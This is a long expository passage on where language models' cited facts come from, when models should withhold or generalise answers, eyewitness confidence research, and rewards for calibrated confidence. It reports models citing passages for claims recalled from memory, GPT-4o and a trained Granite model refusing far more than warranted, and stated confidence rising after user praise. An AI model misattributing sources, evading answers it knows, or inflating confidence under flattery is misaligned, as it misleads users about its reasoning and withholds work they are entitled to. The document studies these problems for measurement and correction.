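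A more direct test is to change the fact itself. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages. They counted the new answer as coming from the passages if it contained the false value, and from parametric memory if it repeated the original.

Six models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights drew between 1.2% and 15.7% of their classifiable claims from memory. The rate tended to rise with size within one family of models, presumably because larger models store more information. The four models with at least 3 billion weights gave citations for 89 to 100% of the claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages. Readers therefore can't tell from a citation whether the model used the source.

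The rate also depended on how strange the false value was. For a model with 7 billion weights, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, but 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Ignoring a passage that puts a film in the eighteenth century is arguably good judgment. These rates also come from passages that contradict the model's memory, so they may not match how often models rely on memory when the passage agrees with it.

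Abbas and colleagues then tried an automatic checker that estimates whether a passage supports a claim. It could not identify which claims came from memory. With the 7-billion-weight model, claims from memory received higher average support scores for their cited passages than the other claims did (0.329 against 0.214), although none of those passages contained the claimed value. A weak checker could explain some of this, but three alternatives did no better. In ordinary use the problem is more basic, because a model can answer from memory and still cite a passage that agrees with its answer.

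### Looking for the source inside the model

A model can produce the same words by reading a document or by recalling it from training. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) named this problem in the title of their paper, *The Attribution Blind Spot*, and explored whether the model's internal activity might reveal the source of an answer when the text does not.

Their method compares two runs of the model, one with a document in its context and one without. A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer its activity is a long list of numbers. For a selection of layers, the researchers computed

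shift = (activity with document − activity without document) · direction

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The direction is another list, calculated from 100 sample documents to capture the most common way that adding a document changes the model's activity. The shift is large if the new document changes the activity in the same way. A simple classifier then used the shifts and some measures of how the output changed to predict whether the document had been in the model's training data.

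Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 250 short Wikipedia passages each. They report the results as AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random passage from the training data higher than a random passage from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. Their method scored between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the model. Methods that use only the probability the model assigns to the passage's text scored between 0.55 and 0.60. Leaving out the measures of output made almost no difference, so nearly all of the information came from the internal activity.

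The comparison between the two runs seems to matter more than the exact formula. Measuring only the size of the change in activity, regardless of direction, gave an average AUC of 0.812, close to the full method's 0.836.

A high score does not mean that the model answered from memory. The classifier learned to recognise familiar documents, but a model can take its answer from the text of a familiar document just as it can from a new one. It can also answer from memory when the document is new, if the training data contained the same fact elsewhere. Yu and colleagues say that their method finds average differences between groups of documents and cannot establish the source of a single answer. That would require examples in which they knew which source the model had used.

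It is also unclear whether the classifier recognises familiar documents. The "familiar" passages came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the "unfamiliar" ones from after January 2018. But the models came out in 2024, so their training data probably included many of the later articles, and the classifier may partly be separating older articles from newer ones. It did well on a collection of books, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97, but no better than chance on another Wikipedia collection. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how that collection divides its documents, but the result is also consistent with a classifier that relies on differences in date or subject.

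Abbas and colleagues knew which source their models had followed, because they had altered the passages. They compared ten ways of detecting claims that came from memory rather than from the passages. The best methods compared the probabilities a model gives to the disputed word with and without the passages, and had an average AUC of about 0.79. That is too low for flagging individual claims when few of them come from memory. An AUC of 0.79 roughly allows a detector to catch 70% of the claims from memory while also flagging 30% of the rest. If 80 of 1,000 claims came from memory, that detector would flag 56 claims correctly and 276 wrongly.

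They conclude that the detector measures what a model knew, not what it used. A model that already knows a date gives it a high probability even without the passage, but may still have taken the date from the passage when it answered.

### Training a model to name its sources

Developers could also try to give models the source labels that human memories lack. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models (2024)* describes an early attempt. The researchers first inserted an identifier into each pretraining document, so that the model could learn to associate facts with documents. They then trained it to give the identifier of a supporting document along with its answer. This worked when they also augmented the data with varied versions of the training examples.

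A model trained this way recalls both the fact and the identifier from its weights, so it could produce the wrong identifier. But a checker can look up the document and see whether it contains the fact. This would have immediately exposed the citation to Williamson's nonexistent article. Finding the fact there would not prove that the model learned it from that document, especially if many others also contain it.

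Much of the later work trains models to cite passages in their context instead. Abbas and colleagues point out that these methods reward well-supported citations, and that post-rationalised citations are often well supported. Khan and Bhuyan propose rewarding faithfulness too. A developer could do this by altering a passage during training and rewarding the model only if its answer and citation change to match.

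### Checking a three-sentence answer

Until such training is reliable, a checker can combine the source question with the alteration test. Suppose a user gives a model this leaflet and asks for a short history of the bridge:

> The Forth Bridge opened on 4 March 1890 and still carries trains between Edinburgh and Fife. UNESCO made it a World Heritage Site in July 2015.

The model answers:

> The Forth Bridge opened in 1890 (leaflet). John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it (leaflet). It was 125 years old when it became a World Heritage Site (leaflet).

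All three sentences are true, and all three cite the leaflet. The checker can find out more as follows:

1. **Ask for labels.** Have the model mark each claim as "read", "recalled" or "inferred". It should copy the supporting words for a claim it read, and list the facts behind a claim it inferred. It should also be able to answer "both read and recalled", like the participants who could choose "both". The labels are only a starting point, because a model can get them wrong.
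2. **Match the quotations.** Search the document for the exact words and check that they support the claim.
3. **Alter the document.** Change a fact slightly wherever it appears, including in titles, and ask the original question in a fresh context. The fact must not appear in the question.
4. **Remove the evidence.** Delete the supporting words, or the whole document, and ask again.
5. **Repeat the original.** Run every version several times, including the unaltered one, since answers can vary without any change to the document.

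For the bridge, the checker changes 1890 to 1893. The results might look like this:

| Claim | Label and quotation | Opening date changed to 1893 | Leaflet removed | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1890 | "Read"; words found | Answer changes to 1893 | Still 1890 | Leaflet, though the model also knows the date |
| Designed by Fowler and Baker | "Read"; no words found | No change | No change | Memory |
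| 125 years old | "Inferred"; both dates found | Answer changes to 122 | Still 125 | Calculation from the leaflet's dates |

The opening date shows why removing a source gives weaker evidence than altering it. The model still answers 1890 with the leaflet gone, which shows only that it can produce the date without the leaflet. Its answer changes to 1893 when the leaflet's date does, and this shows that it follows the leaflet. If it had kept answering 1890 while citing the altered leaflet, the original citation would be suspect, even though its quotation matched perfectly.

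Removing the leaflet is more useful for checking the designers' names, which the leaflet never mentions. The model gives the names with or without the leaflet, so it is evidently relying on memory. The citation is wrong, so the checker needs another source for the claim. If the names changed from one attempt to the next, they would probably be guesses.

The checker should test whether the age changes by the right amount. Moving the opening date three years later should reduce the age by three. A model that wrote "opened in 1893" and "125 years old" would probably have recalled the age, or failed to do the subtraction.

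A model might also answer, "The leaflet gives 1893, but I believe the bridge opened in 1890." This is a faithful report, because it separates what the model read from what it recalled. The largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested, with about 15 billion weights, did something similar in about a quarter of cases. A program that searches only for one date or the other could not classify such answers, so a person should read them.

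When a model answers wrongly about an altered document, only an answer that matches the original value is good evidence of memory. Other wrong answers are harder to interpret because the alteration can also cause ordinary reading errors. *MemoReason (2026)* compared nine models on factual documents and fictitious versions of them. All nine did worse on the fictitious versions when they had to extract an answer from the text, six of them significantly.

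After these checks, a faithful version of the answer would be:

> According to the leaflet, the Forth Bridge opened in 1890. I recall that John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it, but that isn't in the leaflet. Going by the leaflet's dates, the bridge was 125 years old when it became a World Heritage Site.

Each altered run produces a new answer, so the test shows how the model tends to use the leaflet but cannot prove how it produced the original answer. The test also takes several runs for each fact, which is too slow for every sentence of a long report. A checker can match all the quotations automatically and keep the alteration test for claims that someone will act on. The test is most useful for documents that may differ from what the model learned in training, such as a revised price list or an amended law.

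## Deciding whether to answer, answer more generally or withhold

Knowing where a detail came from doesn't settle whether to report it. A witness may be fairly sure that a car was dark blue, and a model may only weakly encode the year a bridge opened. Each can state the detail, give a vaguer version, or leave it out. Leaving it out avoids an error if the detail is wrong but loses a fact if it is right.

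### Koriat and Goldsmith's model

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, describe how a person makes this decision:

1. The person searches memory and finds a best candidate answer.
2. They estimate the probability that it is correct, which psychologists call monitoring.
3. They compare the estimate with a response criterion, the probability they require before they will answer. The criterion depends on what they gain from a correct answer and lose from a wrong one.
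4. They give the answer if the estimate reaches the criterion, and withhold it otherwise. Setting and applying the criterion is called control.

Judging the result requires two measures. Report accuracy is the share of given answers that are correct, and report quantity is the share of all questions that get a correct answer. Suppose a witness correctly names three of the five people present at an event. Her accuracy is 100% and her quantity is 60%. If she adds a wrong fourth name, her accuracy drops to 75% but her quantity stays the same.

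When people must answer every question (forced report), the two measures are always equal. They can differ only in free report, which allows "I don't know". An accuracy score for a model that answers everything therefore doesn't show how well the model would choose what to leave out.

### What a stricter criterion costs

Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person whose confidence takes one of eleven values: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. All eleven are equally common and perfectly calibrated, so 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. With 1,100 questions, 100 at each level, the results are:

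| Criterion | Answers given | Correct answers | Accuracy | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (answer everything) | 1,100 | 550 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 900 | 540 | 60% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 600 | 450 | 75% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 270 | 90% | 25% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 9% |

The first increases in accuracy remove few correct answers, but later ones remove many more. Raising the criterion from 0 to 0.2 removes 200 answers, of which only 10 were correct. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 300, of which 180 were correct.

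Now suppose the person's confidence is uninformative. It still takes the same eleven values, but half of the answers at every level are correct. With a criterion of 0.5, the person gives 600 answers and gets 300 right, for an accuracy of 50% and a quantity of 27%. Raising the criterion to 0.8 makes the person withhold more correct answers, which lowers quantity to 14%, and accuracy stays at 50%.

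At the other extreme, a person might be certain of every correct answer and give every wrong one a confidence of 0. Any criterion above 0 then produces 100% accuracy without withholding any correct answers.

For withholding to be useful, resolution (how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones) matters more than calibration. Someone who gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated, but can only use that confidence to answer everything or nothing.

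### How well people withhold

An earlier study by Koriat and Goldsmith (1994) compared forced and free report. The option to skip questions raised people's accuracy by 19 percentage points and lowered their quantity by only 3 points, which was not a significant loss. Other participants had a much stronger reason to be careful, because a single wrong answer lost them all their winnings. Their accuracy was another 15 points higher, but their quantity was 13 points lower. A quarter of them made no errors. This matches the simulation, in which each further gain in accuracy brings a larger loss of quantity as the criterion rises.

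In the 1996 paper, 71 students answered 60 general-knowledge questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They then retook the test, this time with the option to skip questions. Each correct answer earned one shekel, and each wrong one cost either one shekel or ten. Students' average confidence was 0.89 in the answers they gave and 0.29 in those they withheld. Among students who wrote their own answers and faced the smaller penalty, accuracy rose from about 47% to 76% when they could skip questions.

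The students relied on their confidence more than was warranted, since it predicted whether they gave an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A second experiment used two sets of equally hard questions, on which students got 11 to 12% right when they had to answer everything. Their confidence was a good guide to whether they were right on the first set and a poor one on the second. According to Goldsmith and Koriat (2008), in *The Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy and Informativeness*, free report raised accuracy to 63% on the first set but only 21% on the second. Quantity was about the same on both.

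Some people's confidence helps distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, but they don't fully act on it. Goldsmith and Koriat describe a study in which patients with schizophrenia relied less on their confidence than healthy people did when deciding whether to answer. A person can therefore report badly because they lack the answer, because they can't tell whether they have it, or because they ignore their own doubts. Better monitoring would not fix the last problem, and people who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would not benefit from a stricter criterion for answering.

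### How sure is sure enough

The criterion should depend on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and "I don't know" scores 0. If the probability of being correct is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

This is above zero only when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

With no penalty for errors, any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. A penalty of 1 sets the criterion for answering at a 50% chance of being right, a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%.

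By this rule, Koriat and Goldsmith's students should have used a criterion of 0.50 when an error cost one shekel and 0.91 when it cost ten. Their actual criteria averaged about 0.61 and 0.84. They were right to raise the criterion for the larger penalty, but they were somewhat too cautious when the penalty was small and not cautious enough when it was large.

The rule can also be used to judge whether the new form was worthwhile for the company with the supplier contracts. The form avoided 60 invented values but lost 36 real ones. If a real value earns 1 point and an invented one loses *c* points, the change is worthwhile when 60*c* is greater than 36, or *c* is above 0.6. An invented liability cap probably does much more harm than that, since someone may rely on it, whereas a person can fill in a blank.

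Most tests of language models set *c* to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank that response below one containing invented facts. Under such scoring, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will beat an otherwise identical model that says it doesn't know. The paper argues that adding a few hallucination tests won't change this while the main tests still reward guessing.

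The paper proposes stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This applies the payoff rule in reverse, choosing the penalty to produce the desired criterion. (The paper's example pairs a target of 75% with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) A target of 0 gives ordinary grading. The paper suggests adding targets to established tests such as SWE-bench, which scores software repairs.

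Stating the target matters because developers would otherwise disagree about how cautious a model should be. If the penalty for errors is hidden, a cautious model outscores a bolder one only when the penalty turns out to be large. If the penalty is known, a single model can adapt and do best at every target. A tester can then vary the target and check whether the model's accuracy and error rate change as they should.

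Even a tiny penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, o4-mini gave slightly more correct answers than the small reasoning version of GPT-5 but nearly three times as many wrong ones. Any penalty above about 0.04 would put the GPT-5 model first. With a penalty of 1, both would score below a program that always said "I don't know", which would get zero.

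Exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalised wrong answers. Goldsmith and Koriat point out that scores on such exams depend partly on how willing a student is to take risks. In two studies they describe, students' criteria for answering differed from the ones that would have maximised their scores. A model may also respond badly to a clearly stated target.

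### Whether models act on their confidence

Testing this requires measuring the model's confidence when it does not have the option to withhold. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four answers. They first made GPT-4o answer every question and recorded the probability it gave to each choice, rescaled to match its real accuracy. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, not answering.

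GPT-4o was more likely to withhold an answer when its earlier confidence was low. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or withhold. Confidence was about ten times as strong a predictor as the question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant information.

The outcome was much worse than in people, though. When it had to answer, GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right. With the option to withhold, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and withheld the rest. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by about 5 points to 69.1%, while the share of all questions it got right fell by about 34 points. This was partly because the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them did. GPT-4o also applied its criterion inconsistently, sometimes withholding answers it was confident about and giving ones it was not.

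Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes the decision by changing the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity over 25 questions where it strongly favored an answer over withholding, and over 25 where that preference was weak. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction that should represent confidence. They then shifted the model's activity in this direction, or in the opposite one, while it handled 500 new questions.

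| Change to Gemma's activity | Questions withheld | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Without any push, the model withheld 28.2% of its answers. The experiment is good evidence that something in the model's activity controls withholding, but it may not be purely confidence. The researchers chose the two groups of questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of withholding, so the direction could include a general tendency to answer, separate from any estimate of being right.

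The accuracy figures also show that Gemma's confidence was a poor guide to which answers were correct. Pushing it towards high confidence made it answer many more questions, and about half of the additional answers were correct. Withholding them had therefore removed many correct answers while improving accuracy only slightly, much as it did for the simulated person with uninformative confidence.

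In the last part of the study, the prompt stated a threshold, as the confidence-target proposal recommends. GPT-4o withheld more answers at higher thresholds, but it was far too cautious. At 80% confidence, it withheld half of its answers when the stated threshold was only about 46%. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma, and the researchers had to try 20 rewordings to find one that worked well. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the main analysis because it almost never withheld an answer. A score on a test with confidence targets could therefore depend heavily on how the instruction is worded, at least for models like these, which are no longer among the strongest.

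A model's confidence may affect one decision but not another. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models how likely they were to solve a problem, before and after they tried. The estimates were related to correctness, but the models did not consistently reason for longer when they were less confident.

The researchers then had an outside program make the decision by collecting both estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and applying a rule fitted to 100 separate problems. If the rule rejected an answer, the program had the model try again, and a final step chose among the attempts. Accuracy on 1,859 problems rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per problem. Combining four attempts at every problem gave 53.7%. A developer can therefore use a model's estimates without relying on the model to act on them, and can have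 it retry a doubtful answer before deciding whether to withhold it.

### Training a model to withhold

Reinforcement learning samples many answers from a model and adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* to train two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" an amount *r* that varied between experiments. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is 2*p* − 1, which is higher than *r* only when *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2.

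| Score for "I don't know" | Worth answering above | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / "I don't know" | Qwen 4B: correct / wrong / "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0% | 61 / 39 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7% | 60 / 33 / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 56 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10 / 41% |

In the top row, neither model used "I don't know". This makes sense, because each question has four possible answers, so even a blind guess is right 25% of the time and declining is never the better choice. At the highest reward, Granite stopped answering, but Qwen became usefully selective. Before training, when Qwen had the option to decline, it answered 65% of questions correctly and 27% wrongly. Training lowered both figures by about 17 points, so about half of the answers it gave up had been right, compared with about 71% of all the answers it gave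 before training.

These figures come from only about 100 test questions, so a difference of a few points means little. The method also failed to teach Granite to withhold on open-ended mathematics problems. Granite almost never answered these with "I don't know" before training, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced 30% of the correct answers at random. The untrained model had answered 46% of the problems correctly and 54% wrongly. After reinforcement learning, it answered 35% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined the rest.

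In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared training the answering model by reinforcement learning with leaving it unchanged and training a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. They used Qwen3-14B and scored it in the same proportions as the confidence-target proposal, with targets of 65% and 85%.

The simplest alternative was a filter that prompted the original model to judge whether its own answer was true, converted the result into a calibrated probability, and showed the answer only if that probability was above the target. The selector was a copy of the model that the researchers trained on 8,000 answers to predict whether each was correct. They tested all the methods on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open.

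| Method | TriviaQA questions answered | Answers that were wrong | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target stated in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best version with reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always withhold | 0% | (none) | 0 | 0 |

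On TriviaQA, the selector gave more answers than the filter and made fewer errors because it had better resolution: both had calibrated probabilities, but the selector's separated right from wrong answers better. A stricter criterion alone would have reduced the number of answers as well as the errors.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because the selector trained on about four times as many questions. Results also varied so much between training runs that Terven and colleagues could not tell whether any of their changes to the reinforcement learning helped. One difficulty, which Jha and colleagues also met, was a lack of variety among responses. The training method compares each response with the others to the same question. If all of them are attempts to answer, the penalty for answering lowers every score equally and cancels out, so the model learns nothing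 about when to withhold. The trained models also hardly adjusted to the stated target. When it rose from 65% to 85%, the share of TriviaQA questions they answered fell by only about 2 percentage points.

No method scored better on NQ-Open than withholding every answer. The selector had been trained on TriviaQA, and 43% of the answers it let through on NQ-Open were wrong, far too many to meet either target. Automatic grading somewhat overstated the errors because it rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, but the selector's score was still slightly below zero after the researchers corrected the grades for a sample by hand. A developer who trains a selector should therefore test it on the kind of question that users will ask.

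### Answering more generally

A speaker who isn't sure of an exact answer can often give a less specific one. Psychologists call an answer's level of detail its grain size. A witness who can't say that an accident happened at 6:13 may be sure that it was between 6:00 and 6:30.

In experiments that Goldsmith and Koriat review, students answered questions such as when Boris Becker last won Wimbledon, once with a three-year range and once with a ten-year range. They then chose which answer they would give as an expert witness. The narrow answers were right about 30% of the time and the wide ones about 75%. Students chose the narrow answer in about 40% of cases, mostly when it was likely to be right, and the answers they chose were right about 60% of the time.

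The results fit a simple rule in which people give the most precise answer that reaches the response criterion and withhold if none does. In one experiment, students switched to the wide answer when their confidence in the narrow one fell below about 0.83, and withheld both when their confidence in the wide one fell below the same level. When precise answers earned more money, both cut-offs dropped to 0.71.

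Memory for details fades faster than memory for the gist, and people adjust by giving less precise answers. Readers of a story about a bar-room argument chose the less precise answer 43% of the time right after reading and 75% of the time a week later. This made them more accurate than if they had always answered precisely. They still fell short of the roughly 80% accuracy they seemed to be aiming for, because they were overconfident.

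People also avoid answers that are too vague to be useful, such as saying that someone drank between 0 and 15 beers. If they only followed the rule, they would almost never need to say "I don't know", since a wide enough range is always safe. But readers of the bar-room story answered "I don't know" 18% of the time, even when they could choose any range. The researchers then asked them for ranges they were completely sure of. These were about half as wide as the ranges from people who had read the story with the numbers blacked out, so the readers had withheld information that an investigator could have used.

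A model can follow the same rule. Suppose it assigns a 40% probability to a dissertation being from 2001, 78% to 2000–2002 and 95% to 1998–2004. It should answer "between 2000 and 2002" if its criterion is 75%, and "between 1998 and 2004" if its criterion is 90%.

Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva developed an early way for language models to answer more generally in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024). Ordinary tests accept a single correct answer, so a model that gives only the right year of birth may get no credit when the test expects a full date. The paper's evaluation accepts correct answers at several levels of detail and also measures how informative each one is. Its method samples several answers from a model and combines them into one that keeps what they have in common. If the samples give different days in August 1961, the combined answer can be "August 1961". DeepSeek-V3's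 three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday have no month or season in common, so the method would not produce a useful answer.

The confidence-target proposal also allows for answers that are less specific. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes the ideal behaviour as giving the most useful response in which the model has at least the required confidence. For Kalai's birthday, that might be "sometime in autumn". A test with only the grades "correct", "wrong" and "I don't know" can't reward this properly, because a model could earn full marks for saying that he was born in the twentieth century. The test needs a scale of credit for less specific answers.

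### Whether rewards for "I don't know" teach evasion

A model trained to say "I don't know" might use it to avoid difficult questions, since saying it takes no knowledge. Granite's complete refusal to answer is an example of this problem. GPT-4o's extreme caution suggests that instructions can cause it without special training.

The payoff rule helps explain Granite's behaviour. Because "I don't know" scored 0.3, answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 65%. A penalty of about 1.9 for wrong answers would produce the same criterion if "I don't know" scored 0. Granite was right less than half the time, so if it couldn't tell which answers were right, refusing everything was the best it could do under that scoring. The simulated person with a confidence of 0.5 in every answer should likewise withhold them all when the criterion is higher than 0.5. Qwen was more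 accurate and better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and it still answered 58% of the questions under the same reward.

Rewarding "I don't know" risks encouraging evasion when the reward is too generous or the model's monitoring is poor, but it doesn't make evasion inevitable. Developers can reduce the risk by matching the penalty for errors to the harm they would do in practice. They can also improve the model's resolution before making it more cautious, and give partial credit for correct but less specific answers so that withholding an answer isn't the only safe choice.

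Studies of withholding also need to report quantity alongside accuracy. Jha and colleagues use abstention recall, the number of "I don't know" responses divided by the total of those responses and wrong answers. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score on this measure. A better test compares the model's total score with what it would get by always answering and by always withholding. Terven and colleagues made the second comparison. On the training score, Qwen earned about 0.50 per question at the highest reward for withholding. Always withholding would have earned 0.30, and the original model would have earned 0.35 by answering everything.

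An evasive "I don't know" is also an unfaithful report, because it misrepresents what the speaker can produce. A model that has a likely answer but isn't confident enough to give it could say, "I have a guess, but I'm not sure enough to rely on it." The user can then ask for the guess and treat it as one. Requiring an answer after each refusal exposes evasion, because a model that usually gets those answers right was withholding things it knew. The two-pass test for measuring honesty uses this idea.

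## Making stated confidence match accuracy

A model can state the probability that a doubtful answer is right, rather than withhold the answer, and let the user decide whether to rely on it. This only helps if, for example, answers given with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. Psychologists have long disputed whether people's stated confidence is accurate enough to use, mostly in research on eyewitnesses, whose confidence can persuade a jury.

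### Confident eyewitnesses

For years, many psychologists thought that an eyewitness's confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) found that the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.14 across witnesses and 0.17 across statements by the same witness, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But the correlation can be low even when confidence is well calibrated, for example if nearly all the witnesses are about equally confident. Later researchers therefore often looked at how accurate witnesses were at each level of confidence.

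Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that the old pessimism about eyewitness confidence was reasonable when police ran lineups badly, but does not apply to good lineups. Under the conditions they call "pristine", the lineup has only one suspect, who doesn't stand out from the others. Police tell the witness that the offender might not be there, and the officer running the lineup doesn't know who the suspect is. That officer records the witness's confidence as soon as the witness picks someone.

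Under these conditions, adults' confidence was strongly related to their accuracy, both in experiments with staged crimes and in police field studies. Witnesses in the experiments who picked the suspect with high confidence were right more than 95% of the time on average.

That figure leaves out many of the witnesses' mistakes. Everyone in a lineup except the suspect is a filler, whom the police know to be innocent, so nobody gets charged when a witness picks one. Suppose 100 witnesses see a six-person lineup that includes the culprit, and 40 confidently pick him. Another 100 see a six-person lineup with an innocent suspect, and 12 confidently pick somebody. If the lineup is fair, about 2 of those 12 pick the suspect and 10 pick fillers. Of the 42 confident identifications of a suspect, 40 are correct, or 95%. If we include the filler picks, 40 of 52 confident choices are correct, or 77%.

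The 95% figure also depends on how often the police have the right suspect. If three times as many lineups had an innocent suspect, there would be 6 confident mistakes about a suspect for every 40 correct identifications, and accuracy would fall to 87%. Police know in advance that the fillers are innocent, but nobody has marked a language model's wrong answers in advance, so the 95% figure is a poor guide to how accurate a confident model should be.

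In *If I'm Certain, Is It True?*, Loftus and Greenspan (2017) considered the review's findings important but objected that police don't always create pristine conditions, as UCI School of Social Ecology's *Eyewitness identifications not always shaky* (2017) reports. Courts are left unsure what to conclude from a confident witness in the many cases where conditions aren't pristine. Laura Mickes, Steven Clark and Scott Gronlund replied that confidence can indicate accuracy even in those cases. According to Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, they argued that a jury may learn more from the witness's confidence than from whether the conditions were pristine.

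Wixted and Wells themselves warn that an unfair lineup seriously reduces the accuracy of even confident identifications. This is compatible with the reply by Mickes and her colleagues, because an unfair lineup could ruin calibration by making witnesses less accurate at every level of confidence, yet confident witnesses could still be right more often than doubtful ones.

Lineups are also an unusually simple test of memory, because the witness makes a single choice. A model's report on a long document is more like the separate statements that Smith and colleagues studied, for which confidence was a weak guide to accuracy. Roediger, Wixted and Desoto note in *The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory* that the relation between confidence and accuracy can even be negative when people judge events similar to those they saw. Results from lineups may therefore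 not apply to a model's report on, for example, fifty similar contracts.

### How praise inflates confidence

In 1998 Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed 352 people a security video of a gunman and asked them to pick him from a set of photographs that did not include him, so every identification was wrong. The experimenter then told some of them, "Good, you identified the actual suspect," told others that the suspect was someone else, and gave the rest no feedback.

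Later, Wells and Bradfield asked how certain the witnesses had been when they made their choice. Those who had heard the praise remembered being more certain, having a better view of the gunman, and picking him out more quickly. In a second experiment, some witnesses stated their certainty before the feedback. The praise then influenced them less but still had large effects on some of their other answers.

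Something similar seems to have happened in many wrongful convictions. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined trial records from 161 cases in which an eyewitness had identified someone whom DNA evidence later cleared. In 57% of them, the records showed that the witness had been unsure at first but was certain by the trial.

Police can avoid this problem by writing down the witness's confidence at the first test, before anyone comments on the choice. The witness may still become more certain, but the record lets a court see that the added certainty came later.

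### Recording a model's first answer

The same practice is useful in a chat. Suppose a user asks when a small museum opened, and the model answers "1987" with 60% confidence. The user replies, "Great, that's what I thought." When the user later asks how sure the model is, it says 95%. The user's agreement might be weak evidence if they had independent knowledge of the museum, but it cannot justify such a large increase if they were guessing too.

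Models can respond to pressure of this kind, as in the long conversations that University of Arizona News described. Ranjan and colleagues found that feedback made one model's confidence in its source judgments misleading.

Software can record a model's confidence much as the police would:

1. Ask for the answer and a probability in the same reply, before the user comments on either. The question should not include the user's own guess.
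2. Store both outside the conversation, where later messages cannot change them.
3. If someone supplies new evidence, such as the museum's website, ask again and store the new probability together with the reason for the change.

A witness's first test can happen only once, but a checker can repeat a model's by asking the original question in a fresh context.

However, a model's stated confidence can be inaccurate even under good conditions. In a test without user feedback, one small model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 53 percentage points. Its developers had only pretrained it and had never rewarded it for stating an accurate probability.

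### Rewarding an accurate probability

Researchers have trained models to state their confidence in words since at least 2022, when Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict how likely its answers were to be correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined this idea with the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason before answering. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by sounding certain when it is guessing.

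Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

Here *a* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated probability of being correct. The squared gap between them is called the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct. If the model states a confidence of 0.6, its reward is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 1.0, its reward is 1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.20.

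More generally, if *p* is the true chance of being correct, the average reward is

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

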